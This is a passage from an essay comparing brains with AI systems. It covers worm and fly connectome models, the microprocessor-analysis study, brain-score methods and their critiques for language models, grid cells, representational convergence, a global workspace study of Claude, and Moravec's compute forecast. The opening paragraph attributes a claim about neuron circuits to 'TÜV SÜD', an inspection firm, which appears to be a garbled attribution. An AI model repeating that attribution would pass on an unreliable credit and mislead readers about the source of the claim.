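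Researchers can also manipulate memory without fully understanding it. They can make a mouse remember something about a smell it has never met, or turn a bad memory into a good one, but nobody can look at a brain and read out what it remembers. Most neuroscientists think that changes in the connections between neurons store memories, while a few argue that molecules inside the neurons also help store them. TÜV SÜD holds that there is still no clear account of how even tens of neurons work together to produce the brain's activity.

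### The worm's wiring diagram

One response is that neuroscientists need more data, above all a connectome, the complete map of neurons and connections. They have had one for the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986, when John White and colleagues in Cambridge published a map of its 302 neurons, with about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one cell releases a transmitter onto another, and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that this map had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly, and cautions that a wiring diagram is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be sufficient.

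Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how far the wiring predicts what the neurons do. They genetically altered worms so that light would activate a neuron and an active neuron would glow. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron in the head for up to half a second and watched all the others. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs (6 per cent), stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

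The researchers then built a computer model from the wiring diagram, with the number of synapses setting the strength of each connection and gene activity indicating whether it excites or inhibits. They stimulated the model's neurons and compared its responses with the measured ones, using

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average response).

Perfect predictions would score 1, and predicting the average response for every pair would score 0. The model scored below 0, so its estimates of response size were worse than using the average.

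Directly connected neurons were still more likely to affect each other, and the likelihood fell as the number of steps between neurons rose. But many directly connected pairs showed no effect, and some pairs with almost no predicted response had a large one.

Part of the trouble is that anatomy can be a poor guide to what a connection does. A neuron called AFD has the chemical equipment to inhibit its neighbour AIY but excites it instead. Randi and colleagues therefore fitted the strength and sign of every connection to the measurements, without allowing new connections. The predictions improved but were still poor.

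Some signals also don't travel through the wiring. Neurons release molecules called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to cells that the releasing neuron doesn't touch. The researchers repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, and the wiring diagram predicted their responses somewhat better than those of ordinary worms. The neuron RID has few and weak outgoing connections, yet stimulating it in ordinary worms strongly activated three types of neuron that the model predicted would stay quiet. These responses were weaker or absent in the mutants.

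The comparison is limited because the model's assumptions about timing may be wrong, and because the worms were immobilised and had genetic changes that made them sluggish even when free to move. Neuropeptides may also matter less for fast signals in large brains, where they have further to drift. Even with these limits, RID's wiring is too weak to account for the responses on any reasonable assumptions.

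Researchers are adding what the wiring diagram lacks. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* provides a draft map of which neurons can signal to which others through neuropeptides. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models the circuit that moves the worm forward and backward. Stimulating the simulated neurons one at a time produces a simulated version of the 2023 atlas. Without stimulation, the model settles into a state that favours moving forward, a bias that other researchers had also found in the worm's network. This is progress on a core group of neurons, but it comes four decades after the wiring diagram.

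### Where wiring does predict activity

The best evidence against this view comes from fruit flies. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Predictions from two models built on fly wiring have agreed with experiments.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 64 types of cell that help the fly see motion. The connectome supplied the connections but not the properties of individual neurons and synapses, so they used deep learning to find properties that would let the network detect movement in videos. They did not train it on recordings from real neurons. The network's predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

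The other model covers nearly the whole brain. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) gave every neuron the same simple rule: add up the incoming signals, let the total leak away over time, and fire when it passes a threshold. When they activated the sugar-tasting neurons in the model, it predicted which other neurons would respond and which the fly needs to start feeding. They confirmed many of these predictions by activating or silencing the same cells in live flies, so a very crude model of a neuron was good enough for this purpose.

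Both groups already knew a good deal about what their circuits do. Lappalainen's group assumed that the cells detect motion and chose the unknown values to fit that assumption, while Shiu's group knew which neurons detect sugar and which extend the fly's mouthparts. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) also used wiring to predict that six types of fly cell belong to a circuit for seeing shapes. He could recognise such a circuit because neuroscientists have studied detectors of edges and angles since Hubel and Wiesel.

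The same wiring map can suggest opposite conclusions when we don't know what a circuit is for. Several analyses of the fly connectome found that a short path links almost any two neurons, which could mean that signals spread easily through the whole brain. But *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* modelled the activity that the wiring would produce and found small, independent groups of neurons, where stimulating one group hardly affected the rest. The paper recommends stimulating real neurons to test which conclusion is right.

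Research on mammals is much further from this stage. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in this sample while the mouse watched videos, so they can compare wiring with function in the same animal. A human brain has more than a million times the volume of this sample.

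### A test on a chip that engineers understand

Neuroscientists who find a pattern in a brain have no established account of how the brain works to check it against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried common neuroscience methods on a machine whose workings are already known. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s microprocessor used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in an almost identical version, the Atari games console.

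Any electrical engineer can explain how this chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, such as "add these two numbers". A part called the decoder turns the instruction into electrical signals, which switch on the unit that does arithmetic. The chip keeps the result in a small store called a register and goes on to the next instruction. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. An analysis would succeed if it recovered something like this description.

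An earlier team had dissolved the casing of several copies of the chip in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors. This produced a complete connectome, accurate enough for a simulated chip to run real games. Jonas and Kording used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours". They simulated ten seconds of each, with nobody playing, and could record every transistor without error, which gave them better data than any neuroscientist has.

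They first examined the wiring with an algorithm for finding types of neuron in a connectome. It sorted the transistors in one region of the chip into several types, some of which corresponded to different jobs, such as storing a value or inverting a signal. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The algorithm had picked up differences in how the transistors were connected, and these differences were not enough to work out what the circuit computed.

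Next they damaged the chip, to study it the way neuroscientists study patients or animals with brain injuries. They jammed one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. Jamming any of the remaining 45 per cent or so made no difference. Each transistor does a small job, such as helping to add two digits, that any program might need. Some stopped only *Donkey Kong* because it happened to need their jobs while starting up and the other two games did not. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that these were *Donkey Kong* transistors.

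Jonas and Kording then treated each switch from off to on as a neuron's pulse, and tested whether a transistor's firing rate depended on the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, much as Hubel and Wiesel had studied cats. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, and their graphs looked like those of real neurons. Yet none of the five they displayed is directly involved in setting the brightness. The relationship probably arose because both brightness and activity changed from one stage of the game to the next.

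Researchers use another method, Granger causality, to look for influence between two regions. They predict region Y's activity from its own past activity, then predict it again using region X's past activity as well. If the second prediction is better, they infer that X influences Y. The table gives the results of this and the three remaining analyses.

| Analysis | Result on the chip | What engineers know |
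|---|---|---|
| Correlations between transistors | Most pairs seemed almost unrelated, but larger groups were clearly coordinated, as in brains | The transistors interact in very simple ways |
| Average activity of each region | Rhythms that resembled brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality | Some true influences, a false link between two parts of the decoder, and a missing link from the accumulator, a store for results, to the registers | The two parts of the decoder work independently, and the accumulator does affect the registers |
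| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing | Both signals are real, but neither reveals how the chip processes an instruction |

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied common neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor. Every method produced results, and several looked much like published findings about brains, but none revealed the processor's instruction cycle, adders or hierarchy of parts. This is strong evidence that these methods can produce convincing patterns without explaining how a system works, so finding similar patterns in a brain does not show that researchers have understood it.

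Jonas and Kording suggest that controlling the program would have helped, because they could have made the chip do nothing but add and then looked for the transistors that mattered. They also suggest that a theory would have helped most obviously, since people who know that processors contain adders can search for one. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise concludes that the study lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs, not data.

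### Replies to the chip experiment

The most obvious objection is that brains differ from chips, and Jonas and Kording agree that people should be cautious in generalising from one to the other. Neurons are noisy, far slower than transistors and connected to many more neighbours, and no engineers planned them. But most of these differences should make the chip easier to study. The chip behaves the same way every time and has one type of component, whereas the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. Anyone making this objection would need to identify a feature of brains that makes these methods work better on them.

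In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Tyler Benster proposes one such feature. Damage to a brain often changes behaviour by degrees, whereas a damaged chip usually either runs the game or crashes. He describes an experiment by Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues on young zebrafish, which swim to hold their place when moving stripes make them sense a current. The researchers recorded nearly every neuron in the brain, found groups whose activity matched the swimming, and destroyed some of these with a laser. Destroying one group weakened the swimming, while destroying another, in an area thought to help the fish swim, made the fish swim more often. Graded effects carry more information than a crash, although the second result shows how easily researchers can misjudge what an area does.

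Benster's stronger criticism is that Jonas and Kording never stimulated small groups of transistors to see what followed. An experimenter who could set the inputs of a few transistors and read their output would soon discover the logic gates, then the adders built from them, and could use the wiring diagram to work up to the whole chip. Neuroscientists can stimulate neurons, as the worm experiments show. But, as Benster admits, nobody knows what the brain's equivalents of gates and adders are, or whether it has any.

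The Neuro4ML course notes point out that there are also better ways to damage a system. Suppose two components back each other up. Removing either one alone has no effect, so someone who damages one part at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Removing both shows that the system needs at least one of them. The Shapley value handles this by averaging a component's contribution over every order in which the components could be added to the system. Whichever backup is added first makes the system work, and the other then adds nothing, so each gets a value of ½. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* applies this method to a network, with the caveat that the value measures how much a part contributes, not what it computes.

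Researchers also disagree about what counts as understanding a system. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik, whose essay about fixing a radio inspired the chip study, thought people understand a system when they can repair it. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) defines reverse engineering by the smallest interventions that would change what a circuit does. It rules out replacing the whole circuit with one that behaves as desired, because that requires no knowledge of how the original worked.

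The chip experiment is evidence against collecting a great deal of data and hoping that an explanation will emerge. It isn't evidence against the temporal-difference theory of dopamine, which started with a formula. Neuroscientists have few theories like that one, so most of the brain is poorly understood, but not all of it. If an analogy relies only on a well-tested part, we can use it before we understand the rest.

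### How brains differ from language models

Neuroscientists know enough to list some large differences between brains and language models. Companies rarely publish training figures for their newest systems, so the table uses Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024.

| | Human brain | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 86 billion living cells of many types | Simple mathematical functions of a few types |
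| Learning rule | Largely unknown | Backpropagation and gradient descent |
| Power in use | About 20 watts | About 5,600 watts for a server with eight processors |
| Energy for learning | About 3,500 kilowatt-hours in 20 years | About 21.6 million kilowatt-hours |
| Language experienced | Under 100 million words by age 13 | About 15 trillion tokens |
| Learning after training | Continues throughout life | Weights stay fixed during ordinary use |

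The training energy follows from Meta's figure of 30.84 million processor-hours, on chips that draw up to 700 watts:

30.84 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts ≈ 21.6 million kilowatt-hours.

This is about 6,000 times what a brain uses in 20 years, not counting the energy for cooling. The comparison is rough, because one server can answer many people at once and the developers had to train the model only once for millions of users. Researchers also disagree about whether the brain's figure should include the cost of evolution. Leo Kozachkov, a computational neuroscientist, wonders in Quanta Magazine whether researchers are "comparing apples to oranges".

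The figure for children comes from BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. A token is on average about three quarters of an English word, so Llama 3.1 was trained on roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as a 13-year-old has heard. Children also see, touch and move about, and people answer them when they speak, so children have sources of information that a text model lacks.

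Whether any of these differences undermines a comparison depends on the conclusion being drawn. The difference in how much language children and models learn from matters a great deal to the argument that children must learn grammar the way a language model does, because a method that needs trillions of words would not work for a child. It matters much less if the question is whether the finished model can translate a letter.

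### Mechanisms and abilities

Neuroscientists don't fully understand the brain, which weakens any argument that starts from how it works. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who studies neural circuits at Newcastle University, thinks AI systems could learn continuously, as people do, if engineers gave them something like neuromodulators. This is a hypothesis, since nobody knows exactly how neuromodulators help people learn, but engineers can test it by building such a network. In preliminary work in 2024, his team reported that networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates.

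The same ignorance weakens arguments that AI cannot do something because it lacks a part of the brain. Ramaswamy also told Quanta Magazine that artificial networks have "no way to reason" as a human brain does, and Cobb said that they "do not understand anything". These claims may be true of the networks' inner workings, but they are poor grounds for predicting what the networks will fail to do, because nobody has shown which features of the brain are needed for reasoning. Artificial networks have no neuromodulators, yet they already beat world champions at chess and Go and predict the structures of proteins.

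We don't need a theory of neurons to observe what people can do. Children learn to talk after hearing a tiny fraction as many words as Llama 3.1 was trained on. This shows that a physical system can learn a language from so few words, and that would be true even if everything neuroscientists now believe about learning turned out to be wrong. Engineers therefore have good reason to look for methods that need less text, but the example of children doesn't show where to look, or whether inherited brain structure accounts for much of a child's ability to learn from so few words.

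Comparing performance doesn't require neuroscience either. A hospital can give the same scans to a group of radiologists and an AI system, and count the mistakes each makes. But because an AI system's skills can be uneven, the hospital would have to test separately whether the system can detect when a scan belongs to the wrong patient.

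## Whether similar activity shows a similar mechanism

Researchers can compare the internal activity of a brain and a language model, as well as their performance. They record both while each processes the same sentences, and test whether the model's activity predicts the brain's. It often does, and some neuroscientists conclude that the two process language in a similar way. Others object that one thing can predict another without working like it. A quartz watch predicts where the hands of a grandfather clock will be, although the watch keeps time with a vibrating crystal and the clock with a pendulum.

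If brains and models share a mechanism, discoveries about brains may hold for models even where nobody has checked. Much less of what we learn about brains applies to models if the two only respond to the same features of a sentence.

### How to compute a brain score

A brain score measures how well a network's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, computed it in four steps:

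1. They took recordings of people reading or hearing sentences, ran the same sentences through a model, and stored the activity of the model's units.
2. Using 80 per cent of the sentences, they fitted a linear map from the model to the brain. For each spot in the brain, the map gives every unit a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the recording.
3. They used the map to predict the recordings for the other 20 per cent, and calculated the correlation between predictions and recordings. They did this five times, holding out a different fifth each time.
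4. They divided the correlation by the noise ceiling, which estimates how well the best possible model could do with such noisy data. To find the ceiling, they predicted one person's recordings from other people's.

Here is an invented example with one unit, one spot in the brain and seven sentences.

| Sentence | Activity of the unit | Recording | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | used for fitting |
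| 2 | 2 | 4 | used for fitting |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | used for fitting |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | used for fitting |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The straight line that best fits the first four sentences is

prediction = 1 + 2 × activity.

For the last three sentences, the correlation between predictions and recordings is 0.5. If the noise ceiling is also 0.5, the brain score is

0.5 / 0.5 = 1, or 100 per cent.

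The predictions are visibly poor, accounting for only 0.5² = 25 per cent of the variation in the recordings. A perfect brain score means that a model predicts the recordings as well as the noise allows, so a model with a perfect score may still predict them poorly.

### A near-perfect score for GPT-2

Schrimpf and colleagues scored 43 language models on three sets of recordings. In the first, ten people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. In the second, five people read separate sentences while electrodes on the surface of their brains recorded activity directly. In the third, five people listened to stories in a scanner. The best model overall was GPT2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. It scored close to 100 per cent on the first two sets and 32 per cent on the stories.

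The noise ceilings for the three sets were 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20. Even a perfect score on the first set therefore means a correlation of about 0.32, which accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in the recordings.

Schrimpf and colleagues put more weight on the finding that models better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44). Skill at other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, showed no such relationship. Models with high brain scores were also better at predicting how long people take to read each word. The researchers concluded that the brain's language system, like the models, is optimised to predict upcoming words.

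They also scored the models before training, with random weights. GPT2-XL still averaged about 51 per cent. Since an untrained model has learned nothing about language, they suggested that the transformer's architecture might already resemble the brain's.

### What the score was measuring

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same three sets of recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* They first looked at how Schrimpf and colleagues had divided the sentences between fitting and testing. Schrimpf's team had shuffled them, so the second sentence of a passage might be used for testing while the first and third were used for fitting. An fMRI signal changes slowly, so the recordings for neighbouring sentences are similar whatever the sentences mean. A map can then do well just by capturing which passage a sentence came from.

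To measure this effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contained no information about language. It gave each passage its own pattern of numbers, with similar numbers for sentences close together. On the shuffled data from the passages, this model outperformed GPT2-XL. It also accounted for 82 per cent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63 per cent in the other. Slow drift may not explain all of this, because sentences in one passage share a topic as well as a time, and the shuffled test couldn't separate the effects of topic and drift.

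When the researchers then held out whole passages, GPT2-XL explained between 3 and 4 per cent of the variance in the recordings, before correction for noise, and the ranking of its layers nearly reversed. The researchers added simple features one at a time to see how much of the model's remaining success these could account for.

| Features | Share of GPT2-XL's success, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
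|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence and its position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| Plus a fixed meaning for each word | 81% | 90% |
| Plus the sense of each word in context | 86% | 93% |
| Plus sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

If each word has a fixed meaning, "mouse" gets the same numbers whether the sentence is about cats or computers. Most of GPT2-XL's success on these recordings therefore needed no understanding of how words combine.

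Sentence length and position alone accounted for essentially all the brain activity that the untrained model had predicted. The activity of a network with random weights can reflect sentence length by accident, because one of GPT-2's fixed functions turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average more than zero. When researchers add up the activity over all the words, longer sentences therefore give larger totals. These findings remove most of the reason to think that the transformer's architecture is brain-like.

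A word's position in its sentence accounted for 82 per cent of the trained model's success on the electrode recordings. On the stories, GPT2-XL did no better than guessing the average every time.

A near-perfect score was the most striking evidence for a shared mechanism, but it is compatible with very simple explanations. These findings do not prove that brains and language models work differently. The datasets were also small, and Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that complex features might matter more with many hours of recordings from each person.

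### Better data and stricter tests

Defenders reply that only one line of research made these mistakes. In *Open reviews* (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase agrees that shuffling any data recorded over time is an error, but says the affected results come from a particular thread of papers. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues extended the criticism to more models and datasets in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (2025), but they accept that many studies avoid the problems. For example, *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) fits its maps on nine stories and tests them on a tenth story.

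With better methods, the predictions still beat chance. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that language models predicted activity across much of the brain in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English or French. But the results did not support Schrimpf's explanation that the match comes from prediction. If it did, the layers that fit the brain best should follow the pattern of surprisal (the training loss on each word), and they did not. The paper suggests that models and brains may mainly share stable information about word meanings.

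*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* offers a related account, in which training a network to predict words may just be a good way to discover useful features of language. The brain needs those features too, whether or not it predicts words. Either account would explain Schrimpf's correlation between next-word prediction and brain scores.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports the most negative result. Jia required a model to beat several kinds of scrambled or random features, reproduce the pattern of similarity between brains, lose accuracy in the right places when a candidate mechanism was removed, and predict brain recordings nearly as well as one recording predicts another. None of the 146 final comparisons passed. The tests did detect an artificial signal that Jia planted, so passing was possible.

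I shouldn't read much into a zero like this without looking at the raw scores, which were poor from the start.

 

Only 35 of the 414 first-stage comparisons showed a positive correlation between the model's predictions and the recordings, whereas other studies routinely find one. In one of the three main datasets, even recordings from another person's brain did not pass the test of similar patterns. Jia draws a conclusion only about this set of data, not about language models in general, and the result doesn't support much more than that.

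*Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (September 2026) tests a more specific prediction, using families of six models that each specialise in a different mental domain. If the likeness between models and brain is real, each specialist should do best in the brain regions that handle its domain. The analysis subtracts the family's average score at every spot in the brain, which removes anything all six models pick up equally, such as sentence length. The specialists did match their own regions better. This is stronger evidence of a similar mechanism than a high overall score, but a specialist might still do better because it represents the relevant words in more detail, rather than because it processes them as the brain does.

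### Vision networks that fail psychological experiments

The same dispute began earlier in the study of vision, where networks trained to recognise objects became the best predictors of activity in the visual cortex. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that these predictions are weak evidence of a similar mechanism because they are mostly tested on ordinary photographs, in which many features occur together. A photograph of a cat usually shows both its outline and its fur, so a network that responds to fur can predict neurons that respond to outlines.

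Psychologists separate such features by experiment. For example, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People usually called them cats, while standard networks of the time tended to call them elephants. Bowers and colleagues list many such failures and recommend judging networks by experiments that change one feature at a time.

*Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?* reviews evidence that networks match human behaviour, including human errors, in several domains. Their preference for texture has also shrunk. In 2023 Google researchers reported that a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters relied on shape 87 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for people. So Bowers and colleagues' examples don't show that networks must see differently from people. Their point about method still holds, because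 the older networks predicted brain activity well while relying on texture.

### Grid cells that depend on the settings

Another kind of evidence is a network that develops something found in the brain without anyone asking for it. Rats have neurons called grid cells, each of which fires at many places that together form a triangular grid across the floor. Neuroscientists think these cells help with path integration, which means keeping track of where you are by adding up your own movements:

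new position = old position + velocity × time

In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on this task, and some of its units fired in grid patterns. Training on the task alone seemed to have produced the brain's solution.

*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), by Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete, examined hundreds of networks trained to navigate and found that most had no grid cells, as *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022) describes. Grid cells appeared only with particular settings and a particular training target, the activity of simulated place cells. Place cells fire at a single location, and each simulated one had a peak of activity surrounded by a dip. The widths of the peak and the dip favour a certain grid spacing, so the designers had partly built the result into the target.

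*Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) seems to contradict this, because it reports grid-like units even in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space. But it adds the condition "under a proper setting of training parameters", which makes the two results compatible. Many kinds of network can form grid cells, even though most networks that learn the spatial task don't. If researchers adjust the settings until grids appear, the grids are poor evidence that the task explains them.

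*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theories, is more favourable to the networks. It finds that a requirement for efficient coding can produce triangular grids by itself, but their axes point in different directions. Adding path integration aligns the axes, as in a group of real grid cells, without researchers having to build the alignment in.

The review also notes that no trained network has yet shown the mechanism proposed in the leading theory of how the brain does path integration. In that theory, some cells fire at grid points only when the animal is heading in a certain direction, and these cells shift the pattern of firing as the animal moves. A network can therefore reproduce the pattern and still update its estimate of position in some other way.

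### Networks that agree with one another

Another reply to the critics is that good networks resemble brains because all good solutions resemble one another. In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, Hosseini and colleagues chose sentences and pictures according to how similarly different networks represented them. The networks predicted brain activity better for the items they represented similarly. In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions of activity from vision networks with different architectures and tasks. The dimensions that many networks shared were also the ones that matched the brain.

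This is good evidence that the match isn't an accident of one model. It also makes brain scores less useful for identifying a mechanism, because if networks built in very different ways share the features that predict the brain, we can't infer from those predictions which way the brain is built.

The broadest version of this idea is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They claimed that more capable networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when one learns from pictures and another from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the hypothesis to brains, on the reasoning that if brains share this representation, whatever makes models converge should also make them fit brain recordings better.

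One way to test for convergence is to ask whether two models have the same idea of which items are alike. For each item, the researcher finds its k nearest neighbours in each model and calculates

overlap = neighbours that both models list / k.

If k is 10 and the two lists for "violin" have three items in common, the overlap is 0.3. The score for the two models is the average overlap across all items.

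Gröger and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the best result. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304, and the best of 2,304 noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of 144. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by scrambling which item in one model corresponded to which in the other and measuring how much similarity remained.

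*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that measures of overall similarity largely stopped rising with model size, but the overlap between neighbours kept rising. Larger models are increasingly alike in placing a violin close to a viola and a sofa close to an armchair, but they may differ in how far they place instruments from furniture. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) replied that the correction can remove the trend in overall similarity when researchers apply it to the best of many layers. Whether models converge overall is therefore still open.

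Researchers also disagree about what similar representations would mean. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations.

Language models also learn from text that people wrote, whereas octopuses and humans evolved their eyes independently. People group violins with violas, for example, and a model may pick up that grouping from the text. Some of the agreement between models and brains may therefore show what the models learned from us, rather than that two independent learners found the same answer.

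### A global workspace in Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) compares a language model with global workspace theory, a theory of the brain that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in the brain outside awareness, and a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. A person can then talk about this information, reason with it and use it for new tasks.

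Gurnee and colleagues looked for information that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was ready to put into words. Let h be the list of numbers at a middle layer of the model, and h′ the list at the final layer, for the same token or a later one. They calculated

J = average of ∂h′/∂h

over a thousand texts. Combined with the model's last step, which turns h′ into a score for each token, J shows which changes at the middle layer make the model more likely to produce a given word. Averaging over many texts picks out a general readiness to use the word. The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space.

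The most informative experiments changed the contents of the J-space. While the model was processing a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Answering questions about the language therefore depended on the J-space, but routine prediction did not.

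Anthropic invited comments from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the neural version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) welcome the work as a landmark but list several parts of the theory that it only partly confirms.

| Part of the brain theory | Evidence in the model | Status |
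|---|---|---|
| A person can report what is in the workspace | The researchers used this to select the J-space | Assumed, so not a test |
| Many processes can use the contents | One swap changed answers to several different questions | Supported |
| Routine processing stays outside | The model's count of characters in a line enters only if a task calls for it | Supported |
| The workspace broadcasts widely | Its representations connect with more of the model's weights than others do | Supported within a single pass |
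| Capacity is small | About 25 words at once, perhaps six ideas; people hold three or four items | Partly supported |
| Entry is sudden and all-or-nothing ("ignition") | Later layers settle on one reading of ambiguous evidence | Partly tested |
| Activity loops back and sustains itself | A transformer passes activity forward only, though its output becomes new input | Largely absent |
| Special neurons carry it | The J-space uses the same units as everything else | Not found |

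The evidence supports the features that concern what a workspace does, while most of the features missing from the model concern how the brain does it. Gurnee and colleagues make the same distinction and do not claim that the model reproduces the brain's full architecture. The resemblance may arise simply because any system that reasons in several steps benefits from storing an intermediate result once, in a form that many other processes can use.

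Some of the later tests were adapted from experiments on people. In one, the model read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to fail when it was supposed to avoid the word. Dehaene and Naccache compare this with how the prefrontal cortex holds back an automatic response. A theory of the brain had suggested what to test, and the experiment could have come out differently.

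Independent work on these results has only begun. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which helps to check the method but not the larger claims. It also notes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question. Dehaene and Naccache think there is no further question once the processing has been explained, but that is a philosophical view that the experiments don't test.

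### Tests that could settle the dispute

If two systems share a mechanism, interfering with it should affect both in similar ways. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* recommends treating AI models as biologists treat mice, by changing them and observing the effects. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) damages selected parts of a language model and measures how much worse the model then predicts fMRI recordings from 112 speakers of English, Chinese and French. But it compares the damaged model only with healthy brains. A fuller test would compare damaged models with people whose strokes have impaired particular language abilities, and check whether the same abilities fail together in both.

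*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) uses another intervention, training small language models to predict brain activity badly while keeping them good at predicting text. Such models are evidence against the idea that a network must represent language as the brain does to predict the next word, at least for models of this size.

Researchers can also use predictions to decide between explanations, provided that rival models predict different results. Ordinary sentences are poorly suited to this because most good models predict much the same response to them. Schrimpf and colleagues recommended collecting recordings for sentences on which models' predictions differ as much as possible. In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a GPT model to choose new sentences that should strongly raise or lower activity in the brain's language regions, and scans of new participants confirmed the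 predictions. This is much better evidence than a fit to old recordings. It would be stronger still if a model based only on how long and how unusual each sentence was had made different predictions that proved wrong.

The dopamine theory met a standard like this with an exact formula, which the comparison between language models and the brain's language system still lacks. Until it has one, a high brain score is a reason to look for a shared mechanism, but not to assume that one exists. The patterns in the microprocessor were likewise only a reason to look further.

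## Whether biological quantities can forecast AI

Some researchers use the brain to predict when AI will match people. They estimate how much computation a brain does, work out when engineers will have that much, and expect human-level AI around then. Forecasters call a biological quantity used this way a biological anchor. These forecasts include dates, so anyone can check them later.

### Moravec's forecast

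The roboticist Hans Moravec made one of the best-known early forecasts in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) retells it through invented conversations with forecasters. Moravec started from the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best, and estimated that the whole brain performs about 10¹³ (ten trillion) operations per second. He then extended a graph of computing power and concluded that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010. He expected human-level AI at around the same time.

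Hardware that matched Moravec's figure for the brain arrived in time. Yudkowsky dates its arrival to 2008, but Japan's Earth Simulator was already running at over 35 trillion operations per second in 2002. Human-level AI did not follow, so either that figure was too low or the hardware was not enough.

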